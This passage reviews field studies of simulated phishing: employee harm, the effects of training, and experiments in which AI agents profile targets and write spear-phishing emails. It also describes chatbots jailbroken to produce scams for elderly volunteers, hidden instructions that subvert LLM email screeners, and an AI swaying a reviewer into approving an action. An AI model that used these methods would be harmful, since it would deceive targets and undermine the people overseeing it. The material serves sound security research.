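GoDaddy apologised too, but added in a statement to the news agency AFP, carried by Gadgets 360, that the test "mimicked real attempts in play today".

On Sunday 18 August 2024, the information security division of the University of California, Santa Cruz, ran a simulated phishing test that falsely told staff, faculty and student employees that a colleague back from South Africa had Ebola. The campus health centre had to issue a notice the same day, *Phishing email with misleading health information* (2024), assuring people that there were no cases. Lookout Santa Cruz reported that the university's security chief apologised the next day for causing "unnecessary panic" and possibly undermining trust in public health messages.

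Alicia Riley, a sociologist there who teaches about Ebola, told the news site that she had believed the email at first. She then thought it through, checked with colleagues and reported it, which is what such a test is meant to encourage. She received a reply congratulating her on spotting a simulated phish. She was still angry, partly because naming South Africa fed existing misinformation and racism about where diseases come from.

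The Ebola story, like GoDaddy's bonus, was modeled on a real example. *Update on phishing scams and cybersecurity* (Hughey, 2024), a dean's message to staff, described the simulation as based on a real incident, and ITPro's *How not to conduct cyber awareness training* (2024) traced it to a phishing email caught some weeks earlier. Santa Cruz had been open about running simulations since at least 2020, but this general notice evidently did not make staff feel that they had agreed to this particular lure.

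### Evidence of harm

An outcry shows that some people were upset, but not how many or for how long. In *Simulated Stress*, Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2024) got closer to an answer by surveying staff at a manufacturing company that sent unannounced fake phishing emails to more than 16,000 employees. As soon as people clicked the link or reported the email, they were invited to fill in a short questionnaire, and 408 did. Those who had clicked felt significantly more stressed than those who had reported the email, and less confident about handling phishing in future. Most people in both groups still thought the campaign was a good idea.

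The comparison probably exaggerates the harm. People who reported the email also got a congratulatory message, which may have cheered them up, and people already having a stressful day may have been more likely to click. But only about 5% of those who clicked or reported answered the questionnaire, so the most annoyed employees may be missing from the results.

Punishment seems to bother people more than the lure does. Schwab and colleagues asked each participant to imagine one version of a campaign at their own company and rate its acceptability from 1 to 10. Asking employees for consent beforehand raised the rating by 0.9 points. A fake promise of more pay lowered it by about 0.5, although that effect was not statistically significant in a second analysis. Making people who clicked attend an interview lowered the rating by 1.6 points, and dismissing them lowered it by 3.4. Sending them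 on a training course made no significant difference. The campaigns were imaginary, though, and a fake bonus probably feels worse to someone who has just watched colleagues lose their jobs.

In a laboratory experiment by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, compulsory training and loss of payment after a click both raised participants' anxiety, while a brief training message improved their behaviour without making them more anxious. Critics also often say that simulations destroy trust between staff and employer, but CREST noted in a separate summary that researchers had not directly tested some of these claims.

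Researchers who only want to measure manipulability can drop the punishments, since these come after the click or password entry they are counting. Using a gentler lure changes the result, because the lure is part of what they are measuring.

### The lures a tester has to leave out

Both apologies amounted to a promise not to use lures that real attackers were already using. Attackers can use lures that a tester who cares about staff will avoid, such as fake bonuses in a year of layoffs, fake outbreaks of deadly diseases, and presumably fake news of a sick child.

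Some of these would probably work very well, because fear and financial need give people a strong reason to act before they check. The evidence is thin, though. News reports of the GoDaddy test give the number of people who clicked but no reliable number of recipients, so nobody can calculate a click rate to compare with that of a milder email. More pressure also may not always work better. PNNL (2023), a US national laboratory, reported a test in which messages that combined several pressure tactics did not get more clicks than messages with fewer. One of the researchers suggested that too many tactics may make the manipulation obvious.

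Even so, leaving lures out can only lower the highest success rate a test finds, or leave it unchanged. In *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*, Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz wanted experiments to be ethical, meaning that participants face no risk, and accurate, meaning that there is no reason to think the measured success rate is higher or lower than a real attack's. They said these requirements conflict. A tester who rules out the cruellest lures can't find out how much they would have raised the rate. Testers could at least publish a list of the lures they rejected, so that a developer reading a low click rate knows which attacks it doesn't cover.

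## UC San Diego Health: ten fake emails, 19,789 employees

From January to October 2023, UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California, sent its staff fake phishing emails on eight days, about one a month. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports how 19,789 doctors, nurses, office workers and other full-time employees responded.

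Employees knew the hospital ran such tests, but not when. The hospital had assured them that their results would not affect their jobs. It held no debriefing afterwards, although some who clicked saw a training page. Because the hospital ran the tests as part of its normal security work and gave the outside researchers only anonymous records, the university's ethics board ruled that the study did not count as research on human subjects. The Indiana researchers had needed a waiver of consent for a fairly similar deception.

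An employee who clicked the link in a fake email failed that test. The security team set up the email system to let the fakes through, and the researchers threw out the results of two groups whose emails the system had blocked by mistake. The click rates below are therefore shares of delivered emails and measure how staff did without a spam filter's help.

### The same staff, very different click rates

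All ten emails were stock templates from Proofpoint, whose software the hospital used for the tests. Each employee received one email a month, and both the selection and the order were random.

| Lure | What the email said | Recipients | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | IT has suspended your account and you must reset it | 4,931 | 1.82% |
| Stolen login | Hackers have your password and you must change it | 12,720 | 1.85% |
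| Benefits enrolment | The enrolment period for staff benefits is coming up | 14,691 | 7.62% |
| Shared document | Someone has shared a file with you | 15,683 | 8.99% |
| Medical document | A doctor has shared a file that needs review soon | 18,438 | 9.20% |
| Document to sign | A financial firm has sent you documents to review | 23,526 | 9.63% |
| Building evacuation | Read and sign the new evacuation plan | 17,359 | 10.33% |
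| Speeding ticket | Pay your fine before it goes up | 17,676 | 18.60% |
| Dress code | There is a new dress code, with discipline for violations | 4,954 | 27.65% |
| Vacation policy | There is a new policy on vacation and sick time | 17,923 | 30.80% |

The vacation email drew 17 times as many clicks per recipient as the Outlook one. The enrolment and vacation emails both claimed to come from human resources and concerned staff benefits, but their click rates were 7.6% and 30.8% respectively. A hospital that had sent only the two password emails could have concluded that its staff would almost never fall for phishing.

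A click rate depends on both the people and the message. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), a European study of 1,300 employees in 20 companies, lists 31 lures with success rates from 0% to 36%. An email about unused vacation days fooled 2.9% of recipients and a password reset fooled 6.2%, whereas in San Diego the vacation email fooled a larger share than the password reset. The wording differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it is a reason not to assume that a lure will work as well in one workplace as in another.

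The vacation email also shows that a lure can work without much pressure. Ho and colleagues describe it as simply announcing a new policy. The two password emails, which threatened people with the loss of their accounts, were the least successful. Tóth and colleagues found no significant link between a lure's success and its use of urgency or authority. Emails that seemed to come from inside the company or appealed to people's helpfulness did somewhat better, though all these correlations were below 0.1.

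### Rating a lure in advance

A company can allow for such differences by rating its lures on NIST's Phish Scale. The tester counts the cues that might give the email away, such as spelling mistakes or an odd sender, and then judges how well the story fits the recipients' work, which NIST calls premise alignment. Infosec Institute's *The Phish Scale* explains how the cue count and premise alignment combine into a rating.

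| | Story fits well | Story fits partly | Story fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cues | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
| Some cues | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
| Many cues | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

The scale seems to rank lures in roughly the right order. In *Does Phishing Training Work?*, Rozema and Davis (2025) used it in tests on about 4,000 people at an American financial technology firm and found that lures rated harder drew more clicks.

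The scale's few categories are too coarse to forecast click rates that range from 2% to 31%. Ho and colleagues did not rate their lures on the scale, but their two benefits emails suggest where a rating might go wrong. Both were relevant to the job of anyone with a staff contract. One possible reason for the gap in their click rates is that benefits enrolment usually happens once a year, so an email about it looks odd in most months, whereas a vacation policy can change at any time. A tester would have to know the recipients' calendar fairly well to predict this. The scale also rates only emails that somebody has already written, so it can't be used to find the worst case.

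### More than half clicked eventually

In the first month, 9.7% of the San Diego employees clicked on a fake email. After eight months, 56% had clicked at least once, 25.9% at least twice, 9.8% at least three times and 3.5% at least four times. One person clicked every time. Hundreds of people ignored seven emails and then clicked on the eighth.

56% of employees clicked at least once, so the clicks did not come only from a small careless group. The lure table implies about 18,800 clicks on 147,900 emails, or 12.7%, with each employee getting about 7.5 emails. If every email had had the same 12.7% chance of fooling every employee, about 64% would have clicked at least once. The actual figure is somewhat lower, so some employees did click more readily than others.

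Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied repeat clicking more closely in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, using 17 campaigns that a large American university sent to 19,341 faculty and staff between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who had not. Hydari and colleagues conclude that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between people. They estimate that a click, together with the training page it triggered, raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. At the top of that range, the earlier click and training page would explain more than half of the 10.7-point gap between the two groups.

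The cumulative figure matters more than any monthly figure for a patient attacker, who can keep sending ordinary emails and may not need an especially convincing one.

### Can training harden people?

The hospital mainly wanted to find out whether training works. It randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups of about 3,950 people. People in the control group who clicked saw an error page with no mention of phishing. Those in the other four groups saw a training page with either a list of tips or a question-and-answer exercise, which was either generic or tailored to the email they had just fallen for.

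Training reduced clicking a little. Averaged over the ten lures, the control group clicked on 13.8% of emails and the four trained groups on 11.9% to 12.2%. Ho and colleagues put the average benefit at 1.7 percentage points. With other factors held constant, the odds of clicking were 9.5% lower in the trained groups (95% interval 5.0% to 13.7%), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But click rates varied far more between lures, by 29 points. Training made almost no difference against the most effective lure, the vacation email, which 31.0% of the control group and 29.9% to 32.0% of each trained group clicked.

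The 1.7 points are an average over everyone assigned to training, including many people who never received any. Only people who clicked saw a training page, and about 90% of staff did not click in a typical campaign. Depending on the type of page, people closed it immediately in 37% to 51% of cases, although software that blocks tracking may have inflated that figure. More than three quarters of visits lasted under a minute, and people finished the training only 24% of the time. They were no less likely to finish on later visits than on the first, so boredom with repeated training doesn't explain the low completion rate.

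The few who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than people who saw one and didn't finish. The exercise may have taught them something, or the people who finished may already have been more careful. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because people who finished the page of tips did no better than those who didn't. This isn't conclusive, because the two groups of finishers may have been quite different people. Finishing the exercise meant answering every question, while finishing the tips only meant pressing a button at the bottom of the page.

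### Why other studies disagree

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a study with a similar design, found that training did harm. It followed 14,733 employees of a large company in logistics, finance, transport and IT for 15 months. The employees knew in general that the company sent fake phishing emails, and each received eight. Only half were shown a training page if they typed in a password or enabled a malicious attachment. The half assigned to training clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half. The gap was wider for typing in passwords or enabling attachments, at 2,730 to 2,155.

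One possible reason is that the page reassured people. Among survey respondents who remembered seeing it, 43% said it had made them feel safe and 40% thought the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 of the 1,000 employees invited to the survey completed it, so this is a guess with some support. Hydari and colleagues similarly report that people at their university who engaged with the training page were more likely to click again than people who dismissed it. At San Diego, each extra page of tips that an employee completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking later. But employees had to click repeatedly to complete several pages, so those who did were probably easier to fool from the start. The San Diego groups assigned to the tips also clicked less than the control group overall, so a page of tips doesn't always backfire.

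Tóth and colleagues are much more positive about training. At their 20 companies, all subsidiaries of one European group, anyone who fell for a fake email had to complete a short course before going back to work. The share of fake emails that succeeded fell from 8.5% in January 2024 to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter of the year. They suggest that their results differ from those of Lain and colleagues, who tested only voluntary training, because their course was compulsory.

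That may be part of the answer, but it is hard to know what caused the fall because Tóth and colleagues describe no untrained comparison group. The companies used 31 lures that varied widely in strength, and a change in the mix could easily halve the success rate. The rate was lowest, at 2.8%, in August, when many staff were on holiday, so factors other than training clearly affected it.

They also credit the immediate feedback for the fact that about 70% of the people who fell for one email never fell for another. But at the emails' average success rate of 5.1%, a person with five emails left would have a 77% chance of avoiding them all without any training. In the study by Lain and colleagues, 69% of those who clicked once never clicked again, even though half of the employees had no training and the other half did worse with it.

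Training companies' own figures tend to have the same problem. KnowBe4 (2026), which supplied San Diego's compulsory annual security course, reports that a year of training cuts susceptibility to phishing by 79%, based on 42 million simulated emails. However many emails it includes, a before-and-after comparison can't show whether clicks fell because staff learned, because the lures got easier, or because staff got used to the tests. At San Diego, Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently people had taken the course and whether they clicked.

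A later experiment at a Swiss company tested mandatory training more directly. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, sent three fake emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees, divided at random into nine groups. Forcing the most susceptible people to do the training brought no significant improvement, but voluntary training did help this time. Among people who gave up a password at least once, 10 of 127 (7.9%) in the control group did so all three times, compared with 1 of 151 (0.7%) in the group that saw a training page. A warning email with no lesson did about as well, at 2 of 136 (1.5%). It told people that they had failed a test and would have to take a course if they failed again, with their manager copied in. Because these counts are so small, the exact sizes of the differences mean little.

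Lain and colleagues conclude that people benefit from being reminded that phishing exists but learn little from the training content. This would explain much of the disagreement between studies. Programmes like the one Tóth and colleagues studied send frequent reminders. The effect of a reminder probably fades, so studies with emails up to two weeks apart should show more benefit than those with emails a month or two apart. This doesn't explain why training did harm in the 15-month study, for which false reassurance is still the best guess. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, also found a negative result among 12,511 people at an American financial technology firm.

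Warnings on the emails themselves did work in the 15-month study. A third of the employees saw a short banner above each fake email saying that it looked suspicious, a third saw a banner that also gave reasons, and a third saw no banner. The group without banners clicked 3,964 times, or on about 10% of emails sent. The other two groups clicked 1,427 and 1,289 times. This effect is far bigger than that of any training in these experiments. It probably overstates how well banners would work in normal use, because the company put them only on its fake emails, and some employees may have learned that a banner meant a test. Warnings also require some other system to detect the suspicious email first.

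### Clicks, passwords and reports

Ho and colleagues counted only clicks. A click alone can do damage if the page it opens installs malware. But some people click just to inspect a site, so the Swiss company counted a test as failed only if the employee then submitted a password.

The share of clicks that lead to a stolen password varies between studies. In the 15-month study, 73% of clicks led to a password or an enabled attachment. That figure is somewhat too high, because the company could not record people who opened an attachment and then closed it. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, staff clicked on 12.5% of delivered emails but submitted passwords in 3.0% of the cases where the fake site asked for one, about a quarter as often. At these two rates, between 7% and 23% of the people who received the San Diego vacation email would have given up a password. The Indiana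 researchers checked whether passwords were real, but neither company in the two Lain studies did, so some of their victims may have typed nonsense on purpose.

Pistachio's *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations* argues for tracking clicks, surrendered passwords, and reports of suspicious emails to the security team together. Pistachio sells phishing tests and training. Its customers' staff received 2.47 million simulated attacks over 12 months, but the findings come from a subset of 123,692 people at 648 organisations. On their first test, 1.57% gave up a password. Over the year, 28.5% of IT staff and 30.3% of technical developers clicked at least once, which suggests that technical knowledge may not protect the people who oversee AI systems.

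*Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* (Pogorelec, 2026) argues that a falling click rate can mislead, because staff may have only learned to recognise the same few templates. Clicks at these organisations rose for the first six months, as the tests became harder and more frequent, and then fell. The article reports that between the six-month and twelve-month stages, clicks dropped by 27% and surrendered passwords by 41%, while about half the tests stayed in the hardest category. A company that tracked only clicks would have missed the larger drop in surrendered passwords. But the two stages cover overlapping rather than identical groups of people, and there was no untrained group here either.

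Reports are harder to interpret. They fell by 19% over the same six months, but clicks fell faster, so by the end of the year staff were reporting emails nearly twice as often as they clicked on them. Pistachio presents this ratio as a sign of growing vigilance. Staff were also getting fewer tests by then (2.8 each, down from 3.5), which would lower any count per person. Training may still affect reporting more than clicking. In their smaller study, Rozema and Davis found that people who did an interactive exercise reported phishing 37% more often than an untrained group, although they call the effect modest.

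Counting reports makes sense for a company because one alert employee can protect many others. About 10% of reports in the 15-month study arrived within five minutes of the email. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing email reached 100 people at a similar company, 8 to 25 of them would report it, and the first report would probably come within five minutes. The security team could then delete the other copies. This helps much less against spear phishing, since there may be no other copies to delete.

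## AI against human experts: 101 volunteers

The fake emails at San Diego were stock templates sent unchanged to thousands of people. In 2024, Harvard researcher Fred Heiding and his colleagues tested spear phishing instead. An AI system researched each target in one group online and wrote that person an email, while another group received an email written by human experts. Just over half of each group clicked.

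People now quote this result without its context. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) gives the same figures as facts about phishing in general, stating that 54% of people click on AI-automated emails and 12% on standard ones. In Heiding's study, each percentage came from a group of 26 people.

### The 2023 study

The team had made a simpler comparison a year earlier. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) sent 112 Harvard students one of four versions of a fake offer of a $25 Starbucks gift card. The control version was a real phishing email from the internet. GPT-4 wrote the second. The researchers designed the third using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making phishing emails credible and relevant that one of them, Arun Vishwanath, had set out in a book. They produced the fourth by using the same rules to guide GPT-4.

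| Version | Share of students who clicked |
|---|---|
| Control | 19–28% |
| GPT-4 alone | 30–44% |
| Human-designed | 69–79% |
| GPT-4 steered by the researchers | 43–81% |

Only 77 of the 112 students later answered the researchers' emails and claimed their reward. Some of the others may never have seen the phishing email, so each rate is given as a range. The lower figure includes all students, and the higher one excludes those who showed no sign of reading their email. Anyone who didn't click got the same message again three days later, so the rates are shares of people rather than of emails sent.

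GPT-4 on its own clearly did worse than the human designers, although the reasons may have little to do with writing ability. Its email didn't name the university, and the researchers gave a logo to both versions that followed Vishwanath's rules. The students had also signed up for the study for a $5 gift card, so an email about a gift card may have looked like their payment. Every email had a footer saying that it came from a research study and not from Starbucks, but only one student mentioned the footer.

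### An AI system that looks people up

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2024 study. The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offering each a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. Volunteers told the researchers their university and field of work. They were told to expect targeted marketing emails, but not that the emails would be phishing or that their clicks would be recorded. The researchers explained everything afterwards. As in the Google DeepMind experiments, participants consented under a cover story.

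The system used an agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to search the web for each volunteer and compile a profile. The agent usually stopped after two to five sources, such as a personal website or a social media page. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also a 2024 model, then used the profile to write an email, which the system sent without anyone checking it.

*Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*, the team's online summary, reports that the researchers examined 51 profiles the agent had compiled on volunteers. They judged 88% accurate and useful and another 8% accurate but not very useful, while 4% contained wrong information. The agent knew each volunteer's university and field, which made it easy to identify the right person even if the name was common.

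The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups. For the last group, two of the researchers could correct the profile or email the AI wrote before the email was sent.

| Group | Email | Clicked | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | One adapted spam email for everyone | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human expert | One email for everyone, by the researchers | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
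| AI | A different email for each person | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| AI with human help | The same, with corrections | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

These click rates are percentages of emails sent. Click rates among delivered emails should be nearly the same, because the researchers had dropped emails that spam filters blocked in pilot tests.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), the preprint of the study, reports that only 60 of the 101 volunteers showed any activity after signing up, meaning that they clicked or claimed their reward within a week. Since 44 people clicked, only 16 of those who didn't click are known to have been active. If many of the other 41 never opened the email, the click rate among people who read it was considerably higher than the rate in the table.

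### Did the AI match the experts?

The two click rates are almost identical, but with groups this small that is weak evidence that the two methods are equally good. The counts are also consistent with a true difference of about 25 percentage points in either direction. Heiding and colleagues had calculated that they needed 100 to 125 people to detect a large effect, and they found one between the AI emails and the control email. Ruling out a 10-point difference between the AI and the experts would have taken roughly 400 people in each group.

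The human side of the comparison was also rather limited. The experts were the researchers, and they wrote a single email for the whole group. Because the recipients ranged from computer scientists to biologists, the email offered research posts in interdisciplinary projects, which almost anyone at a university might want, whereas the AI could mention each person's own work. A fairer comparison would have used an expert who researched each target and wrote to them individually. The researchers did this for four people, but only to time it.

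On the other hand, a mistake may have helped the experts. In 11 of their 24 emails, the link also covered the 25 words after the intended link text. Eight of the 11 people who got these emails clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 (38%) who got the email as intended. Heiding and colleagues suggest that the large block of link text may have caught people's attention, or that a human-looking slip made the email more believable. They also point out that the difference could be chance, which seems right with so few people. But if the mistake did attract clicks, the AI's 54% should be compared with something closer to 38%, which would put the AI ahead.

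Having only one email may have hurt the experts' results and a formatting error may have improved them, but 24 people are too few to measure either effect.

It is also unclear how much of the AI's success came from the researchers' instructions. They wrote more than 2,000 characters of instructions, using the same persuasion techniques as in their own email, and refined them through a lot of testing. The study showed that a 2024 model could apply an expert's method to one person after another without supervision. A model that had to find the method for itself might have done worse, though this is probably less of an obstacle for current models.

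Heiding and colleagues present the result as rapid progress since 2023, and in the preprint they projected that AI would soon overtake human experts. Counting everyone in each group, the click rate for AI emails rose from 30% to 54%, but the rate for human-written emails fell from 69% to 54%, which accounts for 15 of the 39 points by which the gap closed. Better models explain only some of the change, because the lure also changed from free coffee to a research opportunity and the AI now had a profile of each reader. The projection was a straight line through the two years' results, and in a later field study at a German university, human-written spear phishing still beat AI.

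### What the control email was missing

The gap between 12% and 54% is too large to be due to chance, but several things besides personalisation could have caused it. The control email, addressed to "Dear Researcher", advertised a research workshop costing $320. The sample emails from the expert and AI groups offered readers a position or a collaboration and didn't ask for money, which is a better offer regardless of who writes it.

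The dates in the sample emails are also inconsistent. The published control email advertises a workshop beginning on 1 February 2024, while the expert and AI samples have application deadlines in November 2024. If all the emails went out at about the same time, the control group was invited to a course that had ended months before.

A click rate of 54% isn't remarkable for a university. *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018) reports that 55% of 1,350 students clicked on ordinary phishing emails, and that the most successful of the three lures had a rate of 78%. Like the 54%, these figures are shares of emails sent. The AI emails beat a weak spam email by a wide margin, but that doesn't show they would beat a well-chosen generic lure.

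### Why people trusted the emails

The researchers asked everyone to explain in their own words why they had or hadn't clicked. About 40% of the answers in both AI groups gave personalisation as a reason for trusting the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group. One person wrote that the email contained relevant information about their research. People trusted the presentation of the AI and expert emails equally. The most common reason for suspicion was the sender, since the emails came from a domain the researchers had set up.

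These percentages are rough. Forty per cent of a group this size is about ten people at most, and the researchers sorted the answers by discussing them, with no check on whether someone else would have sorted them the same way. People may also not know why they clicked. Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired physician, told Reuters that he didn't "really need a discount" and couldn't explain why he fell for an AI-written discount offer in a later test.

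Still, the answers fit what students said in 2023, when they all received the same offer. Some clicked because they wanted the gift card, and others grew suspicious because no company gives things away for free. If the same feature attracts one reader and warns off another, no single message can work best on everyone. An attacker who can choose a message for each reader should be able to do better than any generic lure. The AI group doesn't really test this, because the system wrote each person one email and never tried a second approach on anyone who ignored the first.

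### What the AI saved

Human help added almost nothing to the click rate. The researchers edited the text of 48% of the emails in the last group, mostly by changing a word or two, and corrected the background research for 8%. Checking and editing took them an average of 2 minutes 41 seconds per email. When they did the whole job by hand for four people, it took about 34 minutes per person. The automated system cost about four cents per email.

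Heiding and colleagues estimate from figures like these that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable, the other number that Microsoft repeats. The estimate rests on generous assumptions. Nobody knows how often a click leads to a theft, so they used the rate at which clicks on legitimate marketing lead to a sale, with 2.35% as the middle value. They valued each successful theft at $136. On these assumptions, a criminal who could otherwise earn the global average wage makes a profit of $98 an hour with the AI and $1.20 with the human expert.

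But this calculation counts half an hour of the human expert's time for every email sent, when in the experiment the experts wrote one email for the whole group. Half an hour spread over 24 recipients is 75 seconds each, and on the same assumptions the expert's profit rises to about $80 an hour. The AI's advantage would then be small, but it would grow again with more varied targets. Heiding and colleagues point out that their one email worked only because everyone in the group was at a university.

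The saving matters less for manipulating overseers, because a system trying to get one particular reviewer to approve one action could afford to spend far more than four cents.

### A test on older people

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Simon Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists to test generic phishing emails on 108 unpaid volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a behavioural study on emails. The journalists had collected several dozen phishing emails from five AI chatbots and picked the nine that seemed most likely to work. The lures included a fake charity and a discount programme for older people. Each volunteer received one to three of these emails, and anyone who clicked went straight to a page explaining the study.

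Twelve people clicked. That is 11% of the volunteers, but only 4.5% of the 268 emails sent.

*We set out to craft a phishing scam* (Reuters, 2025) compares the 11% with a figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients' employees had fallen for 5.8% of simulated phishing emails the year before. Proofpoint's figure is a share of emails, so it should be compared with the volunteers' 4.5% rather than the 11%. By that measure, the older volunteers clicked slightly less often than those employees, even though the reporters had handpicked the messages.

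No group got human-written emails, so we can't tell from the test whether AI made the phishing more effective. Emails from Meta AI got eight of the twelve clicks and those from ChatGPT and DeepSeek got none, but Reuters cautions that the test wasn't designed to compare chatbots. Reuters also acknowledges that picking the most persuasive emails may have raised the click rate. Heiding and Lermen think the rate was probably too low, because the volunteers knew they were in a study on emails and then got several odd ones within a few days.

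The two tests differed in too many ways besides personalisation, including who the readers were and what the emails offered them, to attribute the fall from 54% to 4.5% to personalisation.

### Using a model to catch phishing

The other half of the 2024 study tested whether AI models could recognise phishing. Heiding and colleagues gave 381 emails, 363 phishing and 18 legitimate, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o and asked them to rate how suspicious each one was from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a rating of 50 or more as a warning.

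Claude flagged 97.25% of the phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones. GPT-4o caught only about a quarter of the phishing emails and flagged two legitimate ones. Claude caught all of the AI-written emails and all nine written by human experts. Oddly, the ten it missed were all conventional phishing emails from existing collections, some dating from 2007.

Claude's 97.25% detection rate is probably weaker evidence about phishing in general than it seems. The team's own instructions had produced 301 of the 363 phishing emails, so Claude was mostly recognising one style.

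An even bigger limitation is that the test included only 18 legitimate emails. The real false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 18%, and even much lower rates would be a nuisance. Heiding and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of all email is phishing. At that rate, if a filter caught 97% of phishing and wrongly flagged just 2% of legitimate email, then out of 10,000 emails it would catch 97 phishing attempts and raise 198 false alarms. Two out of three warnings would be wrong, and people would soon learn to ignore them.

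The wording of the question made a large difference to how well the models recognised malicious emails. In 2023 the researchers showed an early version of Claude four emails written by GPT-4. It identified one as malicious when asked what the email was for, and all four when asked how suspicious the email was. A small test of five models in 2024 showed the same pattern. A model doesn't tire, so a company can ask it how suspicious every email is. But some models then flag too many legitimate emails, as Mistral's did.

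Heiding and colleagues also compared the models with their volunteers, counting everyone who didn't click as having detected the phishing. This overstates how well the volunteers detected phishing, since 41 of them had given no sign of reading their email.

*Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns* warns that attackers could use jailbreaks or hidden instructions against a model that screens a person's messages. Heiding and Lermen mention a reported case in which text hidden in an email made Gmail display a false security warning. They doubt that any detector can rely on a message's text alone, because a malicious email and an honest one may be identical in wording. Claude often gave the sender's details as its reason for suspicion, as the volunteers had. Heiding and Lermen would rather give people a reliable way to verify who sent a message, through cryptographic proof of identity.

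## Personalised AI phishing at a German university

In Heiding's 2024 study, 14 of the 26 people who got an AI-written email clicked, but that sample is too small to show how much personalisation helps. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a far bigger test on 7,741 staff addresses at TU Braunschweig, a technical university in northern Germany. About 10% of staff clicked on emails that an AI system had written for them personally, compared with about 4% for generic emails, and Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate.

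The data support a smaller gain from personalisation. Most of the generic emails went to people the AI system could find nothing about online, and these people clicked less anyway. Among people with a public profile, personalised emails got 1.5 to 2.1 times as many clicks as generic ones.

### How the test worked

The university already ran phishing tests as part of its compulsory security training, and the researchers added their emails to that programme. A week before the first fake email, the university told all staff that an exercise was coming, without giving dates, and sent links to training material. It asked them to delete suspicious emails and not to click on links, even if they thought an email was part of the exercise. The fake emails arrived during working hours over two weeks, and a debriefing followed a week after the last one.

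Staff could not opt out. The personnel council, an elected body that represents employees, had approved compulsory tests but required clicks to be anonymous, so the researchers could not remove one person's data. They read all the emails before sending them and rejected four as inappropriate.

The advance notice probably reduced clicking. Staff at San Diego knew only that their employer sometimes ran tests, whereas staff at Braunschweig had just received a reminder. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which people clicked more often without a warning.

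The researchers searched the web for each email address and found public information about 4,010 people. For most of these, a chain of small language models read the first five search results, wrote a profile of the person, chose a suitable sender from a list of invented ones and wrote an email. The topics were mostly academic, such as conference invitations and proposals to collaborate. The researchers ran the models locally rather than using a commercial service, partly because of the university's privacy requirements. Generating 4,010 emails took about 50 hours on one graphics card and cost about $120, or three cents each.

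Czybik and colleagues compared these emails with three alternatives. For the first, a senior researcher wrote individual spear phishing emails to 100 people. The second was a generic human-written email, a password reset adapted from the university's earlier training. The third was a generic AI email, which the researchers picked from three drafts by GPT-4o. It invited staff to take a survey about communication at the university.

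The university set its spam filter to let the fake emails through. This may have made little difference, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it. About 10% of the emails still failed to arrive, probably in part because some addresses were out of date.

### Does personalisation triple the clicks?

Czybik and colleagues' appendix divides the results by whether the recipient had a public profile. The click rates below are shares of delivered emails.

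| Email | Recipients | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI spear phishing | With a profile | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Human spear phishing | With a profile | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic AI | With a profile | 300 | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Generic AI | Without a profile | 1,865 | 1,471 | 47 | 3.2% |
| Generic human | With a profile | 300 | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |
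| Generic human | Without a profile | 1,866 | 1,635 | 65 | 4.0% |

The published click rate for AI spear phishing, 10.0%, is a share of emails sent. The published rates for generic emails, 3.7% for AI-written ones and 4.1% for human-written ones, are shares of emails delivered. As a share of emails delivered, the AI spear phishing rate is 10.4%.

The study's main claim, in its most precise form, is that personalisation raised click rates by a factor of 2.74. That figure compares all the spear phishing, including the human-written emails, with all the generic phishing. For AI spear phishing alone, the ratio is 2.6. *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement by BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where two of the researchers work, describes AI-written emails as three times as effective in one place and 2.4 times in another.

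These ratios all compare different kinds of people. Everyone who got a personalised email had a public profile, but 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people without one. People without a profile clicked on 3.6% of generic emails (112 of 3,106), while those with a profile clicked on 5.9% (32 of 547). A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.01).

One possible reason is that people without a profile use their university accounts less. 83% of the generic emails sent to them were delivered, compared with 91% for people with a profile, which suggests that more of their addresses were dead. Some of those who did receive the email may also rarely check their accounts.

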